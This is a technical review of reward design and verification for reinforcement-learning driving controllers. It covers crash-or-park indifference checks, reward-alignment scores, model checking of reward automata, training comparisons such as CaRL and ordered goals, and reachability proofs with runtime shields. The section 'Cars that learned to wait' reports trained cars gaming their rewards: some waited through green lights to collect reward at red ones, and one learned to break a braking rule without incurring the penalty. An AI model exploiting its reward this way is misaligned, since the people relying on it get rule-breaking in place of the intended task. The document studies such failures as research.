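A reward's indifference point is the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. For all nine rewards in the audit, that rate was higher than the estimated crash rate of a drunk 16–17-year-old driver. Knox and colleagues calculated this benchmark by taking police-reported crash rates for US drivers of that age and multiplying them by 37 to account for alcohol. Even the strictest reward had an indifference point about 2,000 times the benchmark.

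That most cautious reward came from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, and it uses the collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed. The car loses 0.1 at each of ten steps per second, 0.1 whenever it changes speed, and 1000 × (v² + 0.5) in a crash. Knox and colleagues assumed a 40-metre route, which took 29.6 seconds on average, and a time limit of 120 seconds. Completing the route then earns about −31, and staying parked earns −120. A crash halfway at the average speed of 1.35 m/s earns about −2,342. The indifference point is about 25 completed trips per crash, but each trip is only 40 metres long, so this comes to roughly one kilometre per collision. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for the crash, which matches a collision speed of zero. Using that figure would make the reward look even more tolerant.)

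The comparison with human drivers is rough, because police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The result also depends on the time limit. Without one, a parked LeTS-Drive car would lose 1 point per second, and after about 39 minutes its total reward would be lower than if it had crashed. Still, these caveats are far too small to explain a factor of 2,000.

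An indifference point doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash, because a policy that crashes less scores higher if everything else is equal. But small gains in speed or comfort can outweigh rare crashes. If a completed trip returns 100 and a crash returns −900, a policy with one extra crash per 1,000 trips scores higher overall when its gains in speed or comfort add more than 1 per trip.

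The same formula can be used to choose a penalty. Suppose the designer wants driving to score above staying parked only if the car covers at least 800,000 km per collision. With 10 km trips, that means 79,999.5 completed trips for every crash, so the return for a crash has to be

$$G_{crash} = -100 \times 79{,}999.5 \approx -8 \text{ million}$$

which is nearly 9,000 times the original −900.

Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid arbitrary weights by measuring every outcome in money. US government agencies put a value on preventing a death, which the Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed 10 km trip were worth $10 and a fatal crash cost that amount, the indifference point would be one death per 11.6 million km. Someone would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable, but the units make the question clear.

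Discounting can reverse the result of this check. Knox and colleagues leave it out of their calculations because they treat it as part of the learning method, not the task, but most algorithms use it. Suppose the car makes one decision per second and earns 0.1 per second for progress on a 1,000-second trip. A crash halfway carries a penalty of 950. Without discounting, the crashed drive has a return of 50 − 950 = −900, as before. With γ = 0.99, progress contributes about 9.9 and the crash, 500 steps away, subtracts only about 6.2. The crashed drive then has a return of +3.7, which is better than staying parked. A reviewer should therefore repeat the check with the discount factor that will be used in training.

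A penalty that looks severe can still fail this check. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) illustrates its method with a driving task in which success has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. These returns pass the crash-or-park comparison, but a policy breaks even with staying parked at five completed trips per crash, or 55 km per collision on 10 km trips. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. The returns are only an illustration, and nobody trained a car on them.

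The calculation is also a good test of claims about real training rewards. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a collision penalty large enough that avoiding collisions "dominates all other driving objectives". To check this, a reader needs the trip length and the discount factor as well as the penalty, because the penalty must outweigh whatever the other terms can add up to over a whole drive.

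### Whether large penalties stop the car from learning

A serious objection to a crash penalty of 8 million is that it would keep the car from learning to drive. Early in training, a policy that crashes on every other trip would earn more reward by staying parked, so it would learn to stay parked. On this view, the car can gain driving experience only if the penalty is lenient.

Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or add shaping openly and rigorously. They also point out that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. As the car improves, the crash penalty has to rise to keep discouraging the crashes that remain. But the reward is supposed to define the task, which doesn't change as the car improves. They therefore suggest setting the true penalty at the start and training with a much smaller one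 that gradually rises to the true value, so that the leniency is only temporary shaping.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not run the experiment. Gradually increasing the penalty helps an untrained car start moving, but by the last stage the earlier problem returns, and the car must learn from enormous penalties for very rare crashes.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

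The preference check finds a single pair of drives that the reward ranks wrongly. Muslimani and colleagues extend it to many pairs with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of drives, and the software checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order. With P pairs in the same order and Q in the opposite order, the score is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

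where X counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y the pairs that only the person ties. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means the reward reverses every comparison.

The three drives used earlier to compare rewards for the 10-metre rule can serve as a small test. Drive A has gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres, B has a steady 10.5 and C has a steady 9. Someone who cares only about the worst moment ranks B first and A and C equal, while someone who also cares how long the violation lasts still ranks B first but puts A ahead of C.

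| Reward | Score if only the worst moment matters | Score if duration matters too |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −5 per step | 0.82 | 1 |
| Sum of margins | 0 | 0.33 |
| Robustness | 1 | 0.82 |

The sum of margins scores poorly under both rankings. The choice between the other two rewards depends on which ranking is right, which can't be calculated from the reward. A score based on the specification's ranking measures how well the reward matches the specification (verification), while one based on a ranking by people who watched the drives also tests the specification.

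Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score when the drives share the same distribution of starting states and go on indefinitely. But the score doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Ranking a fatal crash above a parked car lowers it as much as misordering two slightly uncomfortable drives. A reward that ranked 99 easy pairs correctly and got only the fatal crash wrong would still score 0.98.

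Two small studies suggest that the score helps designers. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between rewards for a simple simulated task. Muslimani and colleagues report that access to the score raised the rate of choosing a good reward by 41%. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns for each pair of example landings, and six people also saw the score. Spacecraft trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five people. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments per person with the score and 50 without it.

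### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a trusted reward exists, the designer can compare a new one with it directly. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then measures how closely they correlate over a sample of transitions. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in shaping and positive scaling, and 1 if they are exact opposites. If two rewards are a small distance apart under STARC, a family of measures from Skalse and colleagues in 2024, a policy trained on one can lose only a limited amount of return as measured by the other.

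Muslimani and colleagues object that such measures need a true reward to compare against, which designers usually don't have. The objection is weaker for specification-derived rewards, because a reward of 1 for a compliant drive and 0 for any other follows directly from the specification, provided the state includes whatever memory the rule needs. But that reference doesn't reward progress or comfort, so a reward that is practical for training will always be some distance from it. The measure is therefore better for comparing two candidates than for passing or failing one. EPIC's result also depends on the sample. If the sample contains very few near misses, two rewards that differ only in how they score near misses may look almost the same.

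### Model checking the reward

All these methods test a reward on drives that somebody chose. Model checking instead explores every state a model can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the software returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to the failure.

In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues (2018) checked a reward function for a simulated racing car. They gave the car several goals, such as staying in the middle of the road, holding 100 km/h on straights and avoiding damage, and wrote the reward as six state machines with 21 states in total. They used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, to test properties of the reward over a grid of possible speeds, positions and damage levels. One property was that on a straight road, a car more than 10 km/h below its target speed always gets a negative reward for speed. Software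 then translated the checked model into the program that gave rewards during training, which removed a step where a programmer could introduce a mistake. Mallozzi and colleagues report that the checks helped them find and fix bugs before training.

Another of their properties shows that the queries themselves need checking. In words, it requires the total reward to be positive when the car is undamaged, in the middle of a straight road and within 10 km/h of its target speed. But the printed formula applies only when the speed error is below 10 and the target speed exceeds the actual speed by more than 10. If both conditions refer to the same difference, they cannot both hold, so every reward satisfies the formula. This may only be a printing error, but it is the same kind of vacuous satisfaction that Dokhanchi and colleagues' tool checks for in specifications.

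Correct signs also didn't ensure good driving. The checked reward taught the car to complete 20 laps of an empty track in 2.1 hours, compared with 3.4 for an existing benchmark reward. With opponents on the track, it took 12.0 hours instead of 13.1, but the car spent 37% of its time stuck, compared with 30% under the benchmark. The car stayed in the middle of the road more, but the reward had encouraged that. Knox and colleagues would probably class the term for staying in the middle as shaping, which checking a reward's sign would not detect.

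In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) also checks the priorities between goals, using a left turn at an intersection as the task. A reward automaton keeps separate running totals for safety, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. In its normal state, all three totals grow steadily. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton moves to an unsafe state in which the safety total falls and the others stop growing. Two other states reduce the progress or comfort total.

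Gu gives four example queries, each of which must hold in every reachable state:

- If the car is too close to an obstacle, the automaton is in the unsafe state.
- If the car is safe but moving away from its goal, the automaton is in the state that reduces progress.
- If the car is safe and making progress but accelerating or turning too sharply, the automaton is in the state that reduces comfort.
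- Whenever the automaton is in the unsafe state, the weighted sum of the three totals is zero or less.

The last query tests whether progress and comfort can make up for danger. Suppose the car drives normally for ten seconds, so each total reaches 10, and then gets too close to another car. With equal weights the sum is 30, so the query fails, with this drive as a counterexample. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because any positive weights give a positive sum at that moment. The automaton would need to deduct a large amount or reset the totals when it enters the unsafe state.

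Gu set the weights of an ordinary weighted reward for the same task using the queries and the automaton's behaviour, which revealed mistakes that broke the intended order of priority. For example, accumulated progress rewards could exceed the punishment for unsafe situations. Each query took less than 20 seconds. The resulting reward gives 10 for being safe, 5 for progress and 1 for comfort, plus 100 for progress inside the goal area. Outside the goal area, a safe step without progress scores higher than an unsafe step with progress. But if these rewards add up over a drive, one step with the goal bonus makes up for the safety reward lost in ten steps spent too close to another car.

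A model checker tests only the properties that someone thinks to write. Gu's automaton penalizes a collision by dividing the safety total by a large number, such as 100. This works if the total is positive, because 50 becomes 0.5. But if the car has already been too close for a long time and the total is −50, the division gives −0.5, so the collision raises the total. None of the four queries tests for this. A fifth query, requiring that a collision never increase the safety total, would find the error quickly.

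Gu then compared how fast the car learned with each reward:

| Reward | Shield during learning | Learning time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward automaton | No | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Weighted reward | No | 310.8 s | 500 |
| Reward automaton | Yes | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Weighted reward | Yes | 16.0 s | 20 |

Without a shield, the automaton made learning about 20 times faster. With a shield, which took another 34.8 seconds to compute, learning was almost equally fast with either reward. The speedup seems to come mainly from steering the search away from unsafe actions, which the shield also does. The automaton is useful for finding wrong weights whether or not it speeds up learning.

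This evidence also comes from a single intersection, where the other traffic follows fixed paths and doesn't react to the car. The approach may not scale easily, since in an earlier version of the tool, the time needed to compute a shield grew exponentially with the length of the drive. A property that holds in the model may also fail outside it if the model is too coarse. When Gu reduced the numerical precision and the frequency of sensor readings, the simulated car came closer to obstacles than the safe distance, even with a shield.

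The same software can also show that no reward would help. Before training, Gu checks whether the model contains any path that avoids collisions and stays on the road, and whether any such path reaches the goal. The two checks together took less than three seconds. If either answer is no, the designer has to change the task, the car's available actions or the time limit.

### Whether a complete method exists

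Abouelazm and colleagues searched the literature in 2024 for a comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards and found none. The closest they found was the list of eight checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand. In particular, they thought it impractical for a person to look for every way a reward might encourage bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving. They suggested that software that generates dangerous traffic scenarios could be a starting point for an automatic version.

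Someone may have built one since, but several newer systems that might seem to qualify do something else. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses AI agents to write the code for driving rewards and judges each reward by the success rate of the policy trained on it. This automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warned about. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds failed drives to its library of test scenarios, much as Abouelazm and colleagues had in mind. But it too relies on how the trained car behaves, so a failure could come from the reward, the training or both.

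*HERALD* (2026) is a closer match, although it audits rewards for AI systems that must retrieve evidence before answering a question, not for driving. It treats the reward as a program under test and compares pairs of outputs, one of which breaks an exact rule, to see whether the violation scores higher. It also tests safeguards separately, because combining many penalties can hide when one cancels another. In its training experiment, only 18 of 58,368 trajectories triggered the added safeguard, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the safeguard reduces violations in normal use.

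The same test would be easy to set up for the gap rule. An engineer could take recorded drives that obey the rule, move the car ahead one metre closer at the tightest moment so that the gap falls below 10 metres, and check that the return always goes down. A reward based on robustness would pass, but so would the faulty average-gap reward, because moving the car ahead closer also lowers the average. To expose the fault, the engineer would also have to improve the drive elsewhere, such as by lengthening the gap at another moment.

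## Training experiments with specification-derived rewards

A reward can pass every check made before training and still produce a car that breaks the rules, so researchers also train controllers and test how they drive. Six projects from 2024 to 2026 did this in simulation with rewards based on driving rules, and their results are mostly encouraging. However, only two compared collision rates with those of a car trained on a more conventional reward, and both also changed something besides the reward.

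The value of such a comparison depends on what the researchers measured and held fixed. If they scored the car by the same reward they trained it on, a high score shows that training worked, but the car may still break the rules. If they added several rules at once, readers can't tell which ones helped. If they tuned their own method but copied the baseline from an older paper, the tuning may explain the difference.

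### Ordered goals against a weighted sum

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained cars in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. They ranked five goals: safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), keeping clear of other road users, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The ranking follows the rulebook idea, although the goals don't come from the clauses of a traffic code.

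The baseline cars learned from a weighted sum of the same goals. The weights followed *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), which scales each goal's reward to between 0 and 1 and sets its weight by the goal's priority level. The new method keeps the goals separate. For each possible action, a network estimates the range of returns the car might get on each goal. The software first discards any action that is clearly worse on safety than another, then uses the next goal to choose among the rest.

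A tolerance determines what counts as "clearly worse", which avoids the rigidity of a strict ranking. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a strict ranking could keep a car stationary for a negligible gain in clearance.

They trained each version three times and tested each trained car three times, at three junctions that it had not seen in training:

| Traffic density | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ordered goals | Successful crossings, weighted sum | Successful crossings, ordered goals |
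|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 35.3% | 43.4% | 63.7% |

Putting safety first did not reduce progress. In the densest traffic, the cars with ordered goals covered 69% of their route on average, compared with 56% for those with the weighted sum, probably because a crash also ends the trip.

Abouelazm and colleagues also report that the safety part of the reward improved by 61% in the densest traffic, while the collision rate fell by only 34%. This difference is a good reason to ask for collision rates rather than reward values.

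The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers trained each version only three times, and the weighted sum's collision rate in the densest traffic had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The result also depends heavily on the tolerance. Cars with ordered goals succeeded in 63.7% of the densest tests with a tolerance of 0.2, the figure in the table, but in 45.5% with a tolerance of 0.4, hardly better than the weighted sum. The researchers compared the two tolerances at the same junctions they used for the final results but did not try several sets of weights for the weighted sum, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

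### A simple reward with more data

Ordered goals make the reward more elaborate. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, went the other way. Their starting point was Roach, a popular CARLA driving policy whose reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules compute those desired values, so if the rules are poor, the reward favours poor driving. The replacement has one main term:

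$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route covered in the current step. Each factor p_t is normally 1 and drops below 1 while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A serious violation ends the drive, and T is an additional penalty of 1 for a collision or for running a red light.

Multiplying avoids the weighted sum's problem with speed limits. Each metre driven above the limit earns less than the same metre driven legally, and the whole route earns at most 100, so without discounting, speeding can only lower the return.

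Jaeger and colleagues tested both rewards on 36 routes of one to two kilometres, using the benchmark's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. They trained each car five times with the same algorithm, at two settings for how many samples the algorithm averages over in each update of the network:

| Reward | Driving score, 256 samples per update | Driving score, 1,024 samples per update |
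|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The two rewards performed about equally well when each was used at its better setting. The 4-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.4. So with this amount of data, the elaborate reward was unnecessary, but the simple one wasn't clearly better.

The simple reward's main advantage is that it works with large updates, which make it practical to collect data on many simulators at once. With 300 million samples, 30 times as many as before, the driving score rose to 64. The benchmark's measure of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach, and its measure of collisions with pedestrians was 0.01, compared with 0.45.

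That final comparison reflects more than the difference in rewards, because Roach had far less data and used its original training settings. Those settings gave a score of 22, although Jaeger and colleagues had already found settings that raised it to 34. They had also designed their own reward so that the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the driving score. Roach's reward wasn't designed this way, so part of the improvement comes from training on something close to the test.

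A second simulator, nuPlan, provides a more independent check. It uses recorded traffic and scores cars on progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, with a score of zero for a collision. The same method scored 90.6 out of 100 when other traffic reacted to the car, the highest of the learned planners compared, but a planner with hand-written rules scored 92.1. A planner with hand-written rules also did best in CARLA, with a driving score of 73, although it had information about upcoming hazards that the trained cars didn't.

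The CaRL reward also fails the crash-or-park check. A car that crashes halfway through the route earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. A crash with 1% of the route left lowers the total by only 2 points, 1 for lost progress and 1 for the penalty. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that an untrained car doesn't learn to avoid it by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues would call this reward flawed, yet the car trained with it had far fewer collisions than Roach. This result supports the objection that lenient penalties help a car learn. Their check is still useful because it shows where the reward gives the car little reason to avoid a crash. Testers could measure whether this car crashes more often near the end of its routes.

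### When the car has to break a rule

Some situations require a car to break a low-priority rule. In Germany, a driver normally may not cross a solid line, but may do so when an obstacle blocks the lane. For *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues built 1,000 such scenes in CARLA, each with an object in the way on an 80-metre route.

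The reward covers three rules: avoid collisions, stay in lane and stay on the road. Near an obstacle, the software multiplies the penalties for leaving the lane or the road by 0.1, while the collision penalty stays the same. The simulator signals when an obstacle is near, so the experiment doesn't test whether a car could detect on its own when the lower penalties apply.

Bogdoll and colleagues trained six models with different combinations of learning algorithm, reward and output. Some models set the steering and acceleration directly, while others chose a short path for ordinary software to follow. The rulebook reward made no clear difference for the models with direct control. Switching to paths greatly improved the results, and adding the rulebook reward then improved them further. In most of the remaining failures, the car returned to its lane too early.

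The published scores measure how far the car got and whether it finished in the right lane. They don't include a collision rate or a count of unnecessary line crossings, so they can't show whether the car broke fewer rules. The finishing score also resembles the reward's finishing bonus, which is 60 for reaching the end in the right lane and 10 for reaching it in the wrong lane.

It's also unclear why the exception helped. Suppose the scaling factor for the lane rule is 1 and the car spends 20 metres in the other lane. The penalty is 20 points without the exception and 2 with it. Since finishing properly adds 60 points, driving around the obstacle is worthwhile in both cases. At that scaling, the exception would make the manoeuvre easier to discover during training but wouldn't change the best policy.

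### Violations beyond the planner's horizon

A motion planner that looks two seconds ahead may not detect a coming violation until it is too late to avoid it. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. At first, every path the planner considers obeys the rule for the next two seconds. By the time the sign is less than two seconds away, the truck is blocking the car's way back to the right-hand lane.

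Huang and colleagues kept an existing planner and trained only a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward from the car's current situation. The planner uses this estimate in its cost function, so a path costs more if it leads to a place where a violation is likely later. They trained the critic on the STL robustness of three German motorway rules:

- Keep a safe distance, and restore it within a set time after another car cuts in.
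- Don't drive faster than the traffic to the left, unless that traffic is queuing or moving slowly.
- Stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign.

When the reward was based on robustness alone, the critic gave lower values to positions near the goal because the car had fewer steps left in which to collect reward. The researchers therefore added a reward for progress, with a weight of 8 compared with 10 for robustness.

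The experiment used 100 scenes from highD, a collection of German motorway traffic filmed by drones, with a no-overtaking sign added to each scene because the recordings contained none. The baseline was the same planner with an immediate robustness check instead of the critic.

With a sign 300 metres along the road, the critic's scores for the left lane dropped at about 230 metres and the baseline's at 250. At the cars' starting speed of 15 m/s, the earlier drop gives the car an extra 1.3 seconds to change lanes. Some of this difference could arise because the critic received the distance to the sign from 100 metres away, while the robustness check responded only within 50 metres.

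Huang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the baseline, but they support this with training curves and maps of the scores, not with the number of violations by each planner. Worryingly, the average reward for the safe-distance rule fell from about 300 to 150 during training, which they suggest may be due to early overfitting. Over the same period, the critic's predictions came to account for about 90% of the variation in returns, so an accurate critic does not show that the car drives well.

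They also ranked the three rules, with safe distance first and the speed of traffic to the left last. But they trained a separate critic phase for each rule, so the results don't show what happens when the rules conflict.

### Rules with stages and durations

In their highway experiment, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested the car on different formulas from the ones in its reward. The formulas in the reward machine covered at most ten steps, while the test formulas covered 100. Because the formulas differ, a car can't pass simply by earning a high return.

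The test formulas were lenient, though. A car satisfied the right-hand lane formula if it stayed in that lane for about 15 steps in a row at any point, so it could spend the other 85 steps elsewhere. The researchers tried several reward settings and tested the car on 100 drives after every 100,000 training steps. Performance improved with every setting. But they didn't train a car on the simulator's original reward, which covers only speed and collisions, so the experiment can't show that the reward machine was better than the original one.

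The experiments did include a baseline in a simpler task, in which a program has to pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12 by 12 grid, programs trained with the reward machine needed 27 steps on average, compared with 926 for those trained with the ordinary reward. On a 7 by 7 grid there was almost no difference. The ordinary reward arrived only when the door opened, while the reward machine also tracked whether the program had the key. The result is therefore good evidence that tracking stages helps in a long task, but it provides little evidence about traffic rules.

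Bozkurt and colleagues compared two ways of training policies on the same STL rule, one using their automaton and the other using robustness. They report that in several simulated experiments, the policies trained with the automaton learned faster and satisfied long-horizon rules more often.

### Cars that learned to wait

Many driving rules are easiest to obey while standing still, and several of these projects produced cars that took advantage of this. Roach's reward includes a term for matching the desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that some cars learned to hack this reward by waiting through green lights to collect more reward for standing still at the next red. Most of the cars eventually stopped, but even fully trained ones slowed down when approaching a green light, presumably to catch the next red.

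With larger updates, the same reward left the car stationary on many routes, because a stopped car in the right position and facing the right way already earned much of the reward. CaRL avoids both problems by rewarding the car only for covering more of the route.

Penalising a car for failing to brake can also make it stop too early. This happened in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, where the first version of the reward penalised a car that failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. When the researchers shortened the distance, the car learned to break the rule without incurring the penalty. They solved this by placing an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, which made stopping at a light the same task as stopping behind another vehicle.

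The final version had no collisions in 25 test drives, but the results don't include how often it ran a red light, and there was no car with a different reward for comparison. Over a whole drive, the published reward values contradict the claim that avoiding collisions dominates all other objectives. In fast mode, a car can earn up to 3 per second for speed and about 2 per second for a good following distance, and it loses 50 in a collision. A car that drives perfectly for a minute and then crashes therefore has a total of about 250, while one that stands still for no reason loses 10 every second.

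Ordered goals can also make cars somewhat too cautious. Abouelazm and colleagues tested a version that used the order to choose actions but not to train the network. In the densest traffic, it had slightly fewer collisions than the full version (33.5% versus 35.3%). But in about 4% of its drives, the car didn't collide, leave the road or complete the crossing, presumably because it waited until time ran out. The full version had almost no such drives.

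A reward made up only of rules would make this problem worse. The reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* doesn't include completing the trip. A rule that doesn't currently apply scores 0, so the car gains nothing from it. Apart from the rules, only the penalty for departing from an expert's actions discourages the car from standing still.

### What these comparisons can establish

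None of the six projects removed the driving rules one at a time to see which of them mattered:

| Experiment | Relation between test score and reward | Rules tested separately | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Collision rate is a separate count, but the reward also penalises collisions | No | Weights from an earlier paper |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Nearly the same in CARLA, less so in nuPlan | No | Equal data in the small test, much less in the final one |
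| Bogdoll and colleagues | Finishing score resembles the finishing bonus | No, lane and road rules relaxed together | Same reward without the exception |
| Huang and colleagues | Training curves show the reward itself | Trained separately, never combined | Untrained planner with a shorter sign range |
| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues | Different formulas | No | None in the driving task |
| *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework* | Collisions and headway, both also in the reward | No | None |

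Computing time is probably one reason. To measure what each of three rules contributes, researchers would have to train cars on all three rules and on each pair. Five runs for each of these four rewards makes 20 runs. CaRL's large training run took a week on a machine with eight graphics processors, so 20 runs of that size would take the same machine about 20 weeks. Smaller runs would take less time, but CaRL's results show that which reward works better can depend on the training settings.

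A fair comparison can show that one reward led to fewer violations than another with a particular algorithm and simulator, which helps in choosing between rewards. A safety requirement, however, usually sets an absolute limit. Reducing collisions from 54% to 35% of junction crossings is a real improvement, but 35% is still far too high for a car on the road. Even 25 drives without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because the test is so short.

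Gómez Ruiz and colleagues say that a car should be strictly prohibited from accelerating when another vehicle is too close, but their reward only discourages it. For future work, they propose adding a shield, a component that blocks any unsafe action the trained policy chooses.

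## Proofs about the trained controller

A proof about a trained controller can cover every drive within a stated range, while a training experiment shows how the car behaved on the drives tested. The proof starts from the finished controller, so it holds whether the reward was good or bad. Engineers can calculate where a particular neural network could take the car, prove which actions are safe and block the rest, or calculate the probability of a violation in a simplified model of the traffic.

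### Calculating where the car could go

Closed-loop verification starts from a set of situations instead of a single one. Software bounds the outputs the network could give anywhere in that set, calculates every position and speed the car could then reach, and checks whether any of them is unsafe. It then repeats the process from those positions and speeds.

A very small controller is enough to show one step by hand. Suppose it sets the acceleration a from the gap d to the car ahead:

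$$h = \max(0,\; 40 - d), \qquad a = 1 - 0.4\,h$$

The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU, and many neural networks consist largely of ReLUs. The car ahead holds 18 m/s, the car behind is travelling at between 20 and 22 m/s, and the gap is between 30 and 34 metres. A gap below 10 metres is unsafe. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the controller acts once a second and the speed changes only at the end of each second.

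1. **Bound the network.** 40 − d is between 6 and 10, so h is too, and the acceleration is between −3 and −1.4 m/s².
2. **Move the car.** The gap shrinks by 2 to 4 metres, to between 26 and 32. The speed ends up between 17 and 20.6 m/s.
3. **Check for overlap.** No gap in the new range is below 10 metres, so the first second is safe from every starting point.

The main difficulty appears at the second step, where combining the smallest gap (26 metres) with the highest speed (20.6 m/s) gives a gap of 23.4 metres, even though no drive reaches that combination. The car with the 26-metre gap started at 30 metres, so it braked at 3 m/s² and is now travelling at 19 m/s. The true minimum is 25 metres. These errors build up, and after enough steps the calculated range may include unsafe gaps that no real drive would reach. The software then has to report that the result is inconclusive.

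One remedy is to carry forward formulas in terms of the starting values, which preserve the link between gap and speed. Another is to split the set and treat each part separately. Splitting also helps with the ReLU. If the gap d could be anywhere from 36 to 44 metres, h is positive below 40 metres and zero from there up. A single straight-line bound over the whole range, h ≤ (44 − d)/2, allows h = 2 at 40 metres, where the true value is 0. Splitting the range at 40 metres makes the bounds exact on both parts. But a network with 100 such units could need 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so practical tools split only where the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds.

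*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that uses both remedies. One test used a car-following controller with five layers of 20 ReLU units. The model's six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. CLIPPER proved that, for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at 30 m/s. The proof took half a second. Four other programs needed between 10 and 111 seconds, and a fifth reached no conclusion.

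The proof applies only to a narrow set of situations. At the start, the car is travelling at 30.0 to 30.2 m/s, and the car ahead is 79 to 100 metres away and travelling at 32.0 to 32.2 m/s. The car ahead then brakes, but in the benchmark's equations its deceleration only builds up to about 2 m/s², far less than in an emergency stop. The proof covers only the first five seconds. Covering motorway driving would take a great many such proofs, or one with a much larger starting set and looser bounds.

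The method can also give inconclusive results on larger problems. CLIPPER did so on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, and on a spacecraft-docking task with only four. Akinwande and colleagues point out that an inconclusive result doesn't imply that the system is unsafe.

### Proving which actions are safe

A theorem prover can use induction to remove the time limit. If a condition holds at the start of a drive, and every permitted action keeps it true until the next decision, it holds for the whole drive, however long.

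Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did this for two cars in one lane. Their condition is that the rear car would stop without hitting the front car if both braked now, the front car as hard as any car can and the rear car at its guaranteed minimum. The model again uses each car's position, speed and acceleration, plus clocks, and allows the front car any acceleration within its limits at any moment. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, checked the main proof in about 15 seconds and a supporting lemma in another 21, but people first had to write the model and guide the proof.

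The result is a test for each action. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the car behind decides every half second and can brake at 5 m/s² or more, and the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s²:

| Action | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 15 m |
| Hold speed | 25 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 29 m |

The last row agrees with the safe-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety because both derivations assume the same worst case. No action is certain to avoid a crash from a starting distance below 15 metres, so the proof has to exclude those distances.

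Engineers can apply this test while the car is driving, without looking inside the network. Suppose the gap is 27 metres and the network selects acceleration. A runtime monitor rejects the action and brakes instead. A shield like the one Prebet and colleagues tested switches to the network's next most likely action that passes, which might be to hold speed. Both override the network only when the rule is at risk. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines a shield more strictly, as one that intervenes if and only if the drive would otherwise be sure to violate the specification.

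Prebet and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning in a highway simulator and tested it on 1,000 drives. Every drive started from a state where a crash was avoidable, but the car ahead made an emergency stop and the trained car had only its minimum braking power. On its own, the network crashed in 99.6% of the drives. It had seldom met a hard-braking car in training, and the simulator had always given it full braking power. With either the monitor or the shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

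### Checking the network itself

The same test can also show whether a network needs a monitor. A verifier checks whether the network picks a forbidden action in any state that satisfies the proved condition. If the network never does, it can drive without a monitor and the proof still applies.

After 3.6 hours of computing, the verifier had found 14,917 regions of counterexamples for the first network. Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, on harder traffic in which another car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test drives with a braking car ahead.

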